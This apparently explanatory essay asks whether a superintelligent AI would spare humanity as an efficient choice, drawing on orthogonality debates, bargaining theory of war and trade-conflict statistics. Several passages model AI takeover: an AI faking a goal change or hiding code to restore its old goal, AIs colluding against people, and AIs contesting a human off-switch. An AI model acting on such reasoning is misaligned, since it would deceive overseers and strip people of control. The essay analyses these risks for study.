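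The same argument works in reverse. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A superintelligence that wanted people to live could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system, but the size of the solar system would not help them if the superintelligence didn't want them to live.

To spare the planet, an AI would have to give up more than Earth's share of the light. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of their If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that collectors closer to the Sun have to orbit faster than Earth does, so a gap that kept pace with the planet would be hard to maintain. The AI would also have to aim the collectors' infrared radiation carefully to avoid cooking Earth. It would start out on Earth, where it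 could use the oceans for cooling and the planet's matter to build space probes. Any delay would put more distant galaxies out of its reach, because the universe is expanding.

In the sunlight example, the AI kills everyone by building what it wanted to build anyway, and saving them would take extra effort. Efficiency is then a reason not to save them, since leaving the gap would waste a little energy and engineering. Defenders of premise 1 usually picture the opposite case, in which destruction takes extra effort, like sending an army.

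This conclusion assumes that the AI wants all the light it can get and that people cannot pay or force it to leave some. A more easygoing AI might stop after a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky argues that AI companies would not be satisfied with such an AI. If it escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. He adds that even a lazy agent might build a hard-working successor if that took little effort. These predictions about companies and software design are reasonable, but much less certain than the geometry.

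### Why slight concern might be enough

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same small numbers. Christiano argued in the discussion of Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* that a powerful AI would gain very little by killing people. It could develop slightly faster by burning plants and animals for energy, but he considers this gain negligible. Even a moderately advanced civilization could make serious trouble from humanity very unlikely by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. With so little at stake, a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI killed people.

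Suppose an AI captured the Sun's whole output, about 380 trillion trillion watts, and devoted a trillionth of it to people. That share would be almost 500 times the 800 gigawatts their bodies need but only about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it would be enough to keep them alive but not to leave the planet as it is. An AI that had captured 450 such stars could leave Earth its sunlight by giving up a trillionth of its power.

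In effect, Christiano adds a term for concern to the earlier comparison. If H is the welfare that people would lose and w is the weight the AI gives it, the AI leaves the resource alone when S + wH is greater than V − C. Because the AI would give up so little by sparing people, a very small w can be enough. But if w is zero, wH is also zero, however little the AI would give up. The argument therefore relies on the AI being slightly benevolent, and the size of the sacrifice only determines how much benevolence is enough.

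Christiano expects an AI to have some concern for people, because people have some for animals and other weak creatures. He believes that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting what such creatures want. The forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* summarizes his view as being that AI will plausibly be at least somewhat "nice" in this way. Soares doubts this, because he believes that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

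The comparison with animals also shows that slight concern may achieve little. Many people care about chickens, and some have pressed farms to treat them better, but billions of chickens still live in miserable conditions because people want cheap eggs and meat. A small preference for the welfare of others protects them only when no stronger preference conflicts with it. Christiano accepts this limit. He disputes the claim that an AI would kill people merely for their atoms, but he does not rule out that an AI could have stronger preferences that conflict with human survival.

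Shulman largely agrees with Christiano but adds self-interested reasons for an AI to spare people. They might be useful for trade or science, or some other powerful being might object to their deaths. These reasons are part of the efficiency argument, and where sparing people takes few resources, even a minor use for them could be enough. But an AI that only wanted to study humans might keep a few of them, or just records of their brains. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 percent, partly because killing most people might be the easiest way for a relatively weak AI to win a conflict.

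### Could reason correct the goal?

The other way to defend the inference from intelligence to benevolence is to attack the orthogonality thesis. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, distinguish three ways greater intelligence might improve an AI's conduct. The AI might find that good behaviour serves its existing goals, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none of these is likely to be enough without deliberate design. Only the first is an argument from efficiency, and most critics of orthogonality rely on one of the other two.

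An old idea in philosophy, associated with Immanuel Kant, is that reason reveals moral truths and moves those who grasp them to act on them. On this view, a superintelligence would understand morality better than people do and behave better too. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that this would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it.

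Some writers do find it plausible. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum essay, puts the odds that objective moral truths exist at about 85 percent and concedes that its case depends on them. It tries to reduce this dependence with a wager, arguing that if there are no such truths, nothing matters, so it would not be bad if everyone died. This may affect what people should worry about, but not what an AI would do. An AI that found no moral truths would be just as dangerous whether or not the deaths it caused mattered.

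Bostrom replies that even if moral truths exist and move anyone who fully understands them, an AI might be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty to understand them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he could still be excellent at arranging for all his suffering to fall on a Tuesday.

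A moral AI would not necessarily spare humanity either. Suppose the true morality is to maximize pleasure. As Häggström points out, the AI would then have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are surely far from the best arrangement. If moral truth did lead an AI to protect people, its benevolence would have nothing to do with efficiency. The AI would spare people because killing them was wrong, even when killing them would have been more efficient.

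In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the way the risk argument uses the word "intelligence". They argue that the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. But they say a superintelligence would need general intelligence like ours to escape human control, and people with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and revise them. If the two premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion that AI threatens human existence doesn't follow.

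Müller and Cannon illustrate the charge with an imaginary system that plays the board game Go vastly better than today's programs. Those who warn about AI expect it to work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and that it might win more often if it killed everyone. To reach these conclusions, it has to think about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing against a small child may decide that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

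Häggström answers that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to reject the idea. It could also ask whether winning at Go is the best goal to have. But it would need a standard to judge by, and until it changes its goal, that standard is how many games it will win. Switching goals will nearly always look like a mistake by that standard.

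This reply is convincing for an agent with a single, clear and stable goal. Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such goals are possible, and they might not be if moral truth compelled every intelligent agent. He also suggests that people change their goals partly because they don't know exactly what they want. An AI without a clearly defined goal might do the same, and Müller and Cannon would then be right to expect some revision.

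However, reflection could make an AI better or worse. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, and they accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage. Their objection weakens one argument for catastrophe, but it doesn't support the claim that an AI would spare people to avoid waste. If their optimism about reflection is justified, it is because reflection would lead an AI to better goals.

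### Agents that change their goals to bargain better

A further challenge is that self-interest might lead an AI to really care about others. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI might rewrite its own goals to win the trust of other agents. People have little reason to trust an AI's promise to treat them well if it will want to break the promise later. If the AI changes itself so that it wants to keep the promise, and lets others verify the change, they can safely cooperate with it.

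In their story, a weak AI wants only paperclips and fears that its programmers will turn it off, so it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it realizes that everyone else has reason to fear it too, so it splits the weight equally among paperclips, what the programmers want and the flourishing of humanity. It also rewrites its code to make these goals easier to inspect. Each change is worthwhile by its original standard, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if people shut it down. By the time it is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

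This challenge comes closest to saving the inference from efficiency to benevolence. An agent that starts with no concern for people comes to care about them because caring is the best way to achieve its original goal. Because the concern is real, it can, unlike ordinary restraint, remain after the weakness that made it useful is gone.

The conditions are demanding, though. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its new goal. Miller and colleagues note that the AI would do even better if it could fake the change, or hide a virus in its own code that later restored the old goal. If people can't tell a real change from a fake one, the AI gains little by really changing. And if the AI is by far the strongest agent, it doesn't need anyone's trust, so Miller and colleagues say the full orthogonality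 thesis applies.

Miller and colleagues reject the idea that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. They leave open a weaker form of the thesis, that nearly every such combination could exist in at least one environment.

Bargaining can also produce unkind goals. An agent that would hate to receive less than 80 percent of a shared prize may get 80 percent, because its partner would rather have the rest than nothing. An AI might learn to value revenge because that would deter attacks. Miller and colleagues expect that when many AIs compete for barely enough to survive on, all of them will give up most of their original goals for ones that influence other AIs. Such goals would favour people only if people still had something to offer or some way to retaliate.

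### Goals that come from training

All these arguments are about agents that already have a goal, and leave open where it came from. Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections includes the point that nobody will pick an AI at random from the space of possible minds. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another forum essay, argues that some writers slide from the modest claim that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal to the much stronger claim that it is likely to have a hostile one. The essay accepts that Bostrom's arguments refute the idea that AI is bound to behave morally. But we can't infer how likely a goal is from the fact that it is possible.

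Bostrom acknowledged this in part. He wrote that we could predict an AI's goals from what its designers intended, if they were competent enough to carry it out, or from the motives of a human mind they had copied. But he also guessed, in 2012, that it would probably be technically easier to build an AI that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing and then reward the behaviour they want. This makes an AI that cares only about pi much less likely than it seemed when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goal by hand.

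Training on human writing does not guarantee benevolence either. People have written about cruelty and conquest as well as kindness, and a model that learns to imitate all of it does not necessarily adopt the values of the kindest writers. Developers may also reward a model for appearing helpful when it has not helped. Still, training gives a better reason than efficiency to expect some concern for people, and Christiano's argument requires only a little. If developers succeed in making human welfare part of an AI's goal, premise 1 will be true of that AI, because destroying people would be wasteful by the standard of that goal.

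Such a goal would also have to last as the AI grew more intelligent and began to reflect on itself. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström a middle position between orthogonality and the view that every intelligent agent would accept a single moral truth. As an AI reflected, its goals might drift towards one of a limited number of stable end points, some good for people and some disastrous. Developers would then have less freedom to choose the AI's goals than orthogonality implies, and would need to start it close enough to a good end point for reflection to lead it there.

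## Why rational parties fight wars that both would rather avoid

Suppose that premise 1 holds, and that a superintelligence would count the destruction of people and their property as a loss. Premise 2 of the efficiency argument is that an agent will avoid a conflict it sees as wasteful. In the best-known test of this inference, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight although war leaves them with less to share. He set aside wars that leaders start out of folly, or because soldiers and citizens will bear the losses, and considered only governments that count every loss. He proved that, under broad conditions, some settlement is better than war for both sides. The efficiency argument relies on this proof, but its defenders also have to answer Fearon's explanation of why such governments might fight anyway.

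### The bargaining range

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins it all with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, fighting causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, in the same units as the prize. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from a war and will accept any larger share in peace. B expects 1 − *p* − *b*, so it will accept any settlement that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Both states prefer any share for A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war, and this set of settlements is called the bargaining range.

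For example, let *p* be 0.7, *a* 0.1 and *b* 0.15. A expects 0.6 from a war and B expects 0.15. Both prefer peace if A gets between 0.6 and 0.85. This range is 0.25 wide, the sum of the two sides' war costs, so such a range exists as long as war costs either side anything.

Fearon showed that many scholars were wrong to assume that rational states can reach a deadlock, in which each expects to gain more from war than from any deal. Even a state that is likely to win and expects to profit from fighting will still prefer some deal to war. But that deal may require a large concession from the other side. If A holds half the prize today, it would rather fight than leave things as they are, and B has to hand over at least 0.1 of the prize to keep the peace.

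The proof assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that the parties can divide the prize however they like, and that neither party enjoys gambling. A leader who preferred an even chance of winning the whole prize to a guaranteed half of it might turn down every deal in the range. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

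He also measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning, so *a* is smaller when the prize is larger, even if the casualties and destruction are the same. This matters for an AI that wants distant galaxies as well as the Earth, because the losses from a war with people might be tiny compared with what it hoped to gain.

### Secrets and bluffing

Parties can fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. If A and B are each certain of victory, and each expects war losses worth 0.2 of the prize, each will demand at least 0.8 of it, so no division can satisfy both.

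Fearon accepts a standard game theory argument that two fully rational parties with the same information would agree on each side's odds of winning. They can disagree only if at least one knows something the other does not, such as how good its troops are. But they could avoid the war by sharing what they know, so he also has to explain why they keep it secret.

His answer is that each side wants good terms as well as peace, which gives it a reason to bluff. Suppose A and B agree that *p* is 0.7, but A does not know how much B would suffer in a war. A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B's cost is 0.15 and a 20 percent chance that it is only 0.05. If A demands 0.75 of the prize, B will give in either way. If A demands 0.85, B will give in only if its cost is 0.15. Otherwise they will fight, which is worth 0.6 to A. The larger demand is worth 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.80 to A on average,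 which is more than 0.75, so A makes it and accepts a 20 percent chance of a war it knows would be wasteful.

A cannot solve the problem by asking, because B would say that its cost is 0.05 whether or not this was true. B can make its claim more believable by doing something that a state unwilling to fight would avoid, such as mobilizing its army. But these signals work because they risk starting a war.

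Fearon's main example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved over the previous decade. If the Russians had known this too, they might have made the concessions Japan wanted. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

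The historical record only partly supports this account. If secrets about military strength often caused wars, rational leaders would lower their estimate of their own chances whenever an opponent refused to back down. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders doing this. He thinks disagreements about strength may stem more from leaders' limited ability to analyse a complicated situation. This helps defenders of premise 2, since a superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

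However, some wars do not seem to come from ignorance. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that civil wars often go on for years after both sides have learned what the other can do. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made one concession after another. It became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what he wanted. If ignorance had been the only obstacle to a settlement, Britain would have offered Hitler enough to satisfy him once it knew what he wanted.

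### Promises that nobody can enforce

In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it. This can happen even when both sides know everything about each other. The usual cause is a change in their relative strength.

Suppose two states will divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and one of the states is in decline. If it fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of taking both prizes but will lose 0.1 in the fighting, so it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. By next year its rival will be strong enough to win a war for certain, also losing 0.1 in the fighting. The rival will then accept no less than 0.9 of the second prize, which leaves the declining state at most 0.1. Even if the rival gives up all of this year's prize, the declining state gets at most 1.1 by keeping the peace, so it fights.

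If a war now would also cost the rival 0.1, the rival can expect only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from it. Both states would do better with a deal that gives the declining one all of this year's prize and 0.4 of next year's, leaving 0.6 for the rival. But both can see in advance that next year the rival will be able to get 0.9 by force, and that nobody will be able to make it settle for 0.6.

Powell gives the general condition. Let R and D be what the rising and declining sides can each secure by fighting now, R′ what the rising side can secure by fighting in the next period, and T the total value of all the prizes. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that both sides give to gains one period later. Bargaining breaks down if

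δR′ − R > T − (R + D).

The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what the parties would save by not fighting. In the example, where both years count equally, R′ − R is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while the parties would save only 0.2. If the rival grew more slowly, so that the declining state could still get 0.35 of the second prize, the shift would be 0.15. The declining state could then get up to 1.35 by waiting, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

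In Fearon's analysis, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. German leaders feared a stronger Russia in this way before 1914. The rival has a reason to reassure the declining state, and could do so by giving up some of its new strength. But states often bargain over things that are sources of strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small Finnish islands that he seems to have considered necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to extract more concessions, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

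Such demands do not always lead to war. Powell describes Fearon's later result that states will settle peacefully if each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. The danger comes from concessions that change the odds suddenly, such as giving up a mountain pass.

An advantage in striking first can also keep two parties from credibly promising not to attack. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first, but only 0.55 if B did. A settlement has to give A at least 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 to stop A from attacking, but at most 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70 to stop B from attacking, so no settlement can stop both. Fearon doubts that this is often enough to cause a war by itself,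 since states usually live in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept and makes secrets and bluffing more dangerous.

Powell adds that peace can be wasteful too, and that this can cause war, which counts more directly against premise 2. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A state that destroys its enemy can stop paying for defence. Powell finds that, if both sides are patient, at least one will prefer war whenever war would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend on arms in each period. An optimizer that had to guard its data centres against people for ever might also choose to fight in order to avoid waste.

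### Prizes that nobody can divide

Fearon also considers whether wars happen because the parties cannot share the prize, but he finds this explanation less convincing. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle, the candidates could have taken turns, or one side could have paid the other to give way. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts, apparently to avoid fighting over them. When states rule out such solutions, he thinks the reason is usually their domestic politics rather than the nature of the prize.

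Powell argues that bargaining over an indivisible prize fails because of a commitment problem. The two sides could hold a weighted lottery for the prize, as *Freeing Thucydides* proposes, but the loser could still go to war unless something bound it to accept the result.

These models refute the claim that rational parties never fight, but we can't use them to calculate how likely a war is. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In his view, explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

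### Whether advanced AIs could do better

A defender of premise 2 can reply that superintelligences could share secrets and keep promises in ways that states cannot. Clifton describes several of these ways. An AI could let another AI inspect a copy of it, to show how willing it is to fight and what commitments it has made. If it had a weakness that it needed to keep secret, the two AIs could let their copies examine each other and report back only what was needed to reach a deal. To make a treaty binding, they could jointly build a successor AI whose goal was to carry it out.

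Clifton gives three reasons why AIs might still fail to use these methods:

- Making itself easier to inspect could take an AI a lot of time and effort, and rivals that did not bother might overtake it.
- AIs might become able to start a destructive conflict before they could design successors or examine an opponent's code. They would then handle secrets and promises little better than people do.
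- The only way to find out how willing a very complex AI is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it, so full disclosure might never be practical.

The first two problems might be temporary, though they could still last long enough for a war, and the third could be permanent.

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause wars. Suppose two AIs can each make an irrevocable commitment without knowing what the other will do. Each commits to fighting unless it gets 60 percent of the prize, hoping that the other will settle for 40. Either commitment alone might have worked, but together they make war certain. Clifton calls this a problem of incompatible commitments, and notes that better ways to disclose information and make commitments do not remove it. The AIs could reduce the risk by agreeing on a fallback procedure in case their first demands clashed, but they would have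 to agree on it before making those demands.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, raises the same concern. In its model, bargainers need not reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. Each agent might respond sensibly to what it expects the other to do, but both expectations might be wrong.

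Clifton's taxonomy also covers preferences that make conflict more likely. A spiteful agent treats its opponent's losses as partial compensation for its own, which shrinks the bargaining range. An agent that likes risk will gamble on victory more readily. Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers reward AIs for beating their opponents rather than for their absolute performance, an AI can improve its score by accepting losses of its own to hurt them.

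Even if AIs learned to settle every dispute among themselves, people might not benefit. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* warns that AIs better at cooperating may also be better at colluding against humans. People could not use most of the AIs' methods to make deals with them. People cannot hand over copies of their minds for inspection, and a government cannot rewrite its successors' motives so that they will honour a treaty.

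### War between humans and AIs

In a July 2025 paper in *AI and Society*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to humans and AIs of roughly human-level power, and argues that secrecy and commitment problems would both be unusually severe between them.

Governments usually judge an enemy's strength from its past wars and from weapons they understand, but humans and AIs would have no earlier war with each other to learn from. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test score into its chance of winning a war, and biological weapons may not work against AIs. These difficulties would not cause a war if both sides were equally unsure, but Goldstein expects AIs and people to analyse the same evidence differently. He also thinks some leaders will assume that AIs can never be more than docile tools, and will treat human victory as certain.

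That last mistake would be a human one. Peace in the model requires both parties to reason well, so even a perfectly rational AI might face an opponent that refuses every deal in the range. The efficiency argument usually concerns only the AI's rationality.

Power shifts are a more serious problem, because AIs are likely to keep getting stronger. Developers improve them with more data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. Goldstein adds that some of the most important disputes would be about power. People might want to keep an off-switch, while AIs might want the right to improve themselves. As with the Finnish islands, a concession on either point would change what each side could demand next.

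In the two-period example, the declining side starts the war. Here that side would be people, and an AI that expected to become much stronger would have good reason to keep the peace and wait. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will wait, but that Germany and Japan were rising when they went to war in the Second World War. An AI might also attack early because it expected people to do so. If it did wait, people could infer little from its good behaviour in the meantime about how it would treat them later.

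Goldstein thinks that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. Enemies have sometimes spared cities or refrained from using gas, partly because both sides had the same things to lose. AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities. He therefore suggests making the two sides more alike, for example by giving AIs a state with its own territory in a place such as Antarctica. His other proposals include measuring AI capabilities better and capping how fast they grow, so that shifts in power are smaller and easier to predict.

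Barnett, whose exchange with Dai partly inspired Goldstein's paper, is more optimistic. He accepts that rational parties may fight because of commitment problems, indivisible goods or uncertainty about each other's capabilities. But he sees no good reason to think any of these will apply to humans and AIs.

He is probably right about indivisible goods, since people and AIs could trade many things. His argument about uncertainty is also reasonable, because a powerful AI could show what it can do. This would work only if the demonstration did no great harm and did not teach people how to defend themselves. Otherwise, the AI would have the same reason for secrecy that Japan had in 1904.

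Commitment problems are harder to dismiss. If AIs work inside existing legal institutions, as Barnett expects, courts could enforce promises, which nobody can do between states. If AIs also grew stronger gradually, the shift in power in any one year might be too small to cause a war. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* offers some support for this view, although it is about wars between states. It argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily because opposing militaries adapt, so countries should have little reason to start preventive wars over AI.

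But courts can restrain AIs only while those who uphold the law are stronger than those who would gain by breaking it. Dai made this point by asking what would stop the AIs from dispossessing people later. If the AIs came to control most of the world's force as well as its wealth, people would be in the position of the declining state in the second year. As Barnett says, the causes of war need not apply. Whether they do depends on how quickly power shifts and who can enforce agreements, and an AI's intelligence does not settle either question.

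### What a weak party can secure

Suppose that an AI would win a war against humanity with probability 0.99, and that its losses from fighting would equal only 0.001 of whatever the two sides are dividing. It would accept no less than 0.989 in a settlement, so people could get at most 0.011, which is their 0.01 chance of winning plus the 0.001 that the AI would avoid losing. In general, the weaker side can get at most 1 − *p* + *a*, where *p* is the stronger side's probability of winning and *a* is its losses from fighting.

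People might get much less than this. If losing the war meant extinction, they would accept almost any terms, so the bargaining range would run from 0 to 0.011. Fearon shows that a state that can make a final offer and knows its opponent's limit will demand the most that the opponent would accept. An AI in that position could keep nearly everything, and the result could be efficient in the economist's sense because neither side would waste anything on fighting.

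If the prize were the Earth's land, 1.1 percent of it would be about 1.6 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Iran. Eight billion people would have to live and grow their food there, at almost four times the population density of Bangladesh. The same percentage of a much richer future economy could keep everyone comfortable, as Barnett hopes. But part of people's share comes from sparing the AI the cost of a war, and if that cost is fixed, this part does not grow with the economy. The rest depends on people's chance of winning, which would shrink as the AI grew stronger.

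People could ask for more if they could reduce what the AI would gain from war. If a device destroyed 5 percent of the prize when the AI attacked, the most they could secure would rise from 0.011 to about 0.06. The device would have to be automatic, because people who had already lost would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Building it would shift power towards people, which would give the AI a reason to attack before they finished.

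With the vastly stronger AIs that Goldstein sets aside, *p* would approach 1 and *a* would approach 0, so the largest share people could secure would also approach 0.

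## What the statistics show about trade and war

The bargaining model explains how two states can end up in a war that both would rather avoid, but it cannot show how often this happens or whether trade makes it rarer. Political scientists call the idea that trade makes war rarer the interdependence thesis. It holds that two countries fight each other less when they are interdependent, meaning that both would lose by breaking off their relationship. Researchers have been testing the thesis on large datasets since 1980.

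### How researchers test the thesis

Researchers usually analyze pairs of states in a single year, such as France and Germany in 1970. For each pair and year, they record how much the two countries traded and whether they had a militarized dispute, in which one threatens, displays or uses force against the other. They then estimate how the chance of a dispute changes with trade when other factors, such as the distance between the countries, stay the same.

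Most studies take their disputes from the Correlates of War project, which grades them from 1 to 5. Level 3 is a display of force, such as mobilizing troops. Level 4 is a use of force, such as a blockade, and level 5 is a war that kills at least 1,000 soldiers. Wars are so rare that researchers usually combine them with the lesser disputes. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig 2008) counts fewer than 100 wars between states since 1815. Its data for 1950 to 2000 contain 536,381 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year. Only 2,390 of these, or 0.45 percent, involved a conflict at level 3 or above, and only 19 percent of those conflicts were wars. Findings that trade reduces conflict are therefore mostly about blockades, border incidents and shows of force.

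A billion dollars of trade matters far more to Iceland than to the United States, so researchers usually divide the trade between two countries by each one's GDP. John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who did much of the early work supporting the thesis, used the lower of the two ratios, because the country that depends less on the trade is freer to fight. Katherine Barbieri, their best-known critic, used each partner's share of a country's total trade. A country that has little foreign trade but does nearly all of it with one neighbour depends heavily on that neighbour by Barbieri's measure and hardly at all by Oneal and Russett's.

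### Why causation is hard to establish

Countries that trade a lot may fight less because of the trade, but war also cuts trade. Martin and colleagues found that trade between two countries in a militarized dispute falls more than 35 percent below what their size and distance would predict, and takes about 17 years to recover. *Trade in the shadow of war*, a later survey of the field by Martin's coauthor Mathias Thoenig (2024), reports a larger estimate by Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor, whose data include both world wars. They found that trade between enemies fell by 85 percent.

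Much milder quarrels can also reduce trade. Thoenig describes a study that found that countries trade less with China in the year after their leaders receive the Dalai Lama. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) finds that armed conflict and hostility over trade itself both greatly reduce trade, but routine diplomatic friction does not. Some of the association between trade and peace must therefore exist because good relations increase trade.

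Distance distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. Neighbours trade more than distant countries because transport is cheaper, and they also have more disputes, often over borders or ethnic minorities. A study that ignored distance could make trade look dangerous. But allies trade more and fight each other less, so ignoring alliances could make trade look more peaceful than it is.

Researchers have three main ways to deal with these problems. The simplest is to use trade figures from several years before the dispute, but this fails if merchants expect the dispute and leave early. Martin and colleagues found some sign of this. Trade fell for three years before a dispute when they used the United States as a benchmark, but not when they used Switzerland.

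Another way is to compare each pair of countries only with itself over time. This removes the influence of anything that doesn't change, such as distance, but it can discard most of the data. In one version, Martin and colleagues had to drop every pair that had never had a conflict, which left 12,770 of their 223,788 observations.

The third way is to find an instrument, meaning something that changes how much two countries trade but has no other effect on whether they fight. A good instrument comes closest to an experiment, but very few things affect trade between two countries without also affecting their relations in other ways.

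### The dispute from 1980 to 2010

The economist Solomon Polachek published the first large statistical test, *Conflict and Trade*, in 1980. He studied 841 pairs of countries over ten years, using 15 categories of conflict, and estimated that doubling a pair's trade was associated with about 20 percent less hostility. In the 1990s, Oneal and Russett found fewer militarized disputes between countries that traded more with each other, and many other researchers got similar results.

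By contrast, Barbieri found in 1996, and again in a 2002 book, that pairs of countries with closer trade ties had more disputes. Her results fit an older argument that unequal trade causes resentment and gives countries more to quarrel about. But Martin and colleagues point out that she did not control for distance, so her results may partly reflect neighbours' tendency to both trade and quarrel more. Her measure of dependence may also have contributed.

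Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) tried to separate the effect of trade on conflict from the effect of conflict on trade by estimating the two jointly, with an equation for each. They found that conflict reduced trade but found no evidence that trade reduced conflict. This was a more serious challenge than Barbieri's, since it suggested that earlier researchers had mistaken an effect of peace for its cause.

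Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 with a similar pair of equations that accounted more fully for how distance affects both trade and conflict. With that change, they again found that trade reduced conflict. Thoenig finds their treatment of causation convincing. But the two teams used much the same method and reached opposite conclusions because they handled distance differently, so neither result can be very secure on its own.

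Erik Gartzke accepted that capitalism promotes peace but argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that economic development and open capital markets matter more than trade in goods. Like Angell, he thought conquest brings less in a developed economy. Capital markets also help governments bargain. A leader who threatens war frightens investors and so hurts his economy, which shows his rivals he is serious, much as mobilizing an army would.

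If Gartzke is right, studies of trade may partly reflect the effects of wealth and finance, since rich countries with open markets also trade a lot. His argument about capital markets also differs from the one the efficiency argument needs. In his account, the losses from a crisis keep the peace by revealing information, so they would help less when neither party can trust the other's promises.

### Trade with everyone else

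Most of these studies looked only at trade between two countries. Martin and colleagues concluded that increasing both countries' trade with the rest of the world makes war between them more likely.

Their reasoning starts from the kind of bluffing that Fearon described. Two governments that might be bluffing are more likely to settle a dispute if a war would cost them a lot together. In simplified form, the probability that their dispute ends in war is

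1 − (*A* + *Bx* − *Cy*)² / *V*²

Here *x* is what a country imports from the other side as a share of its income, and *y* is what it imports from everyone else. *A* is what the two would lose from war damage if they had no foreign trade, *B* reflects how much a war would disrupt trade between them, and *V* measures how much they hide from each other. *C* is positive as long as a war does more damage to their own economies than to their trade with others. The first bracketed expression is the total loss from war.

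Trade between two countries raises what they would lose by fighting each other, which makes war less likely. Trade with other countries lowers this loss, because people can keep buying much of what they need from those countries during the war. Martin and colleagues found that imports from countries outside a dispute fell by about 5 percent at most, and exports to them did not clearly fall.

Thoenig's survey contains a later version of the model with realistic values for the losses. For the average pair of countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, imports from each other make up 3.6 percent of spending on tradable goods and imports from elsewhere make up 105 percent (each figure is the sum of the two countries' shares, so it can exceed 100). In this model, a dispute between them has a 54 percent chance of ending without a full-scale war. That chance would rise to about 70 percent if the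 two countries doubled their trade with each other, or fall to about 44 percent if they instead imported a fifth more from everyone else.

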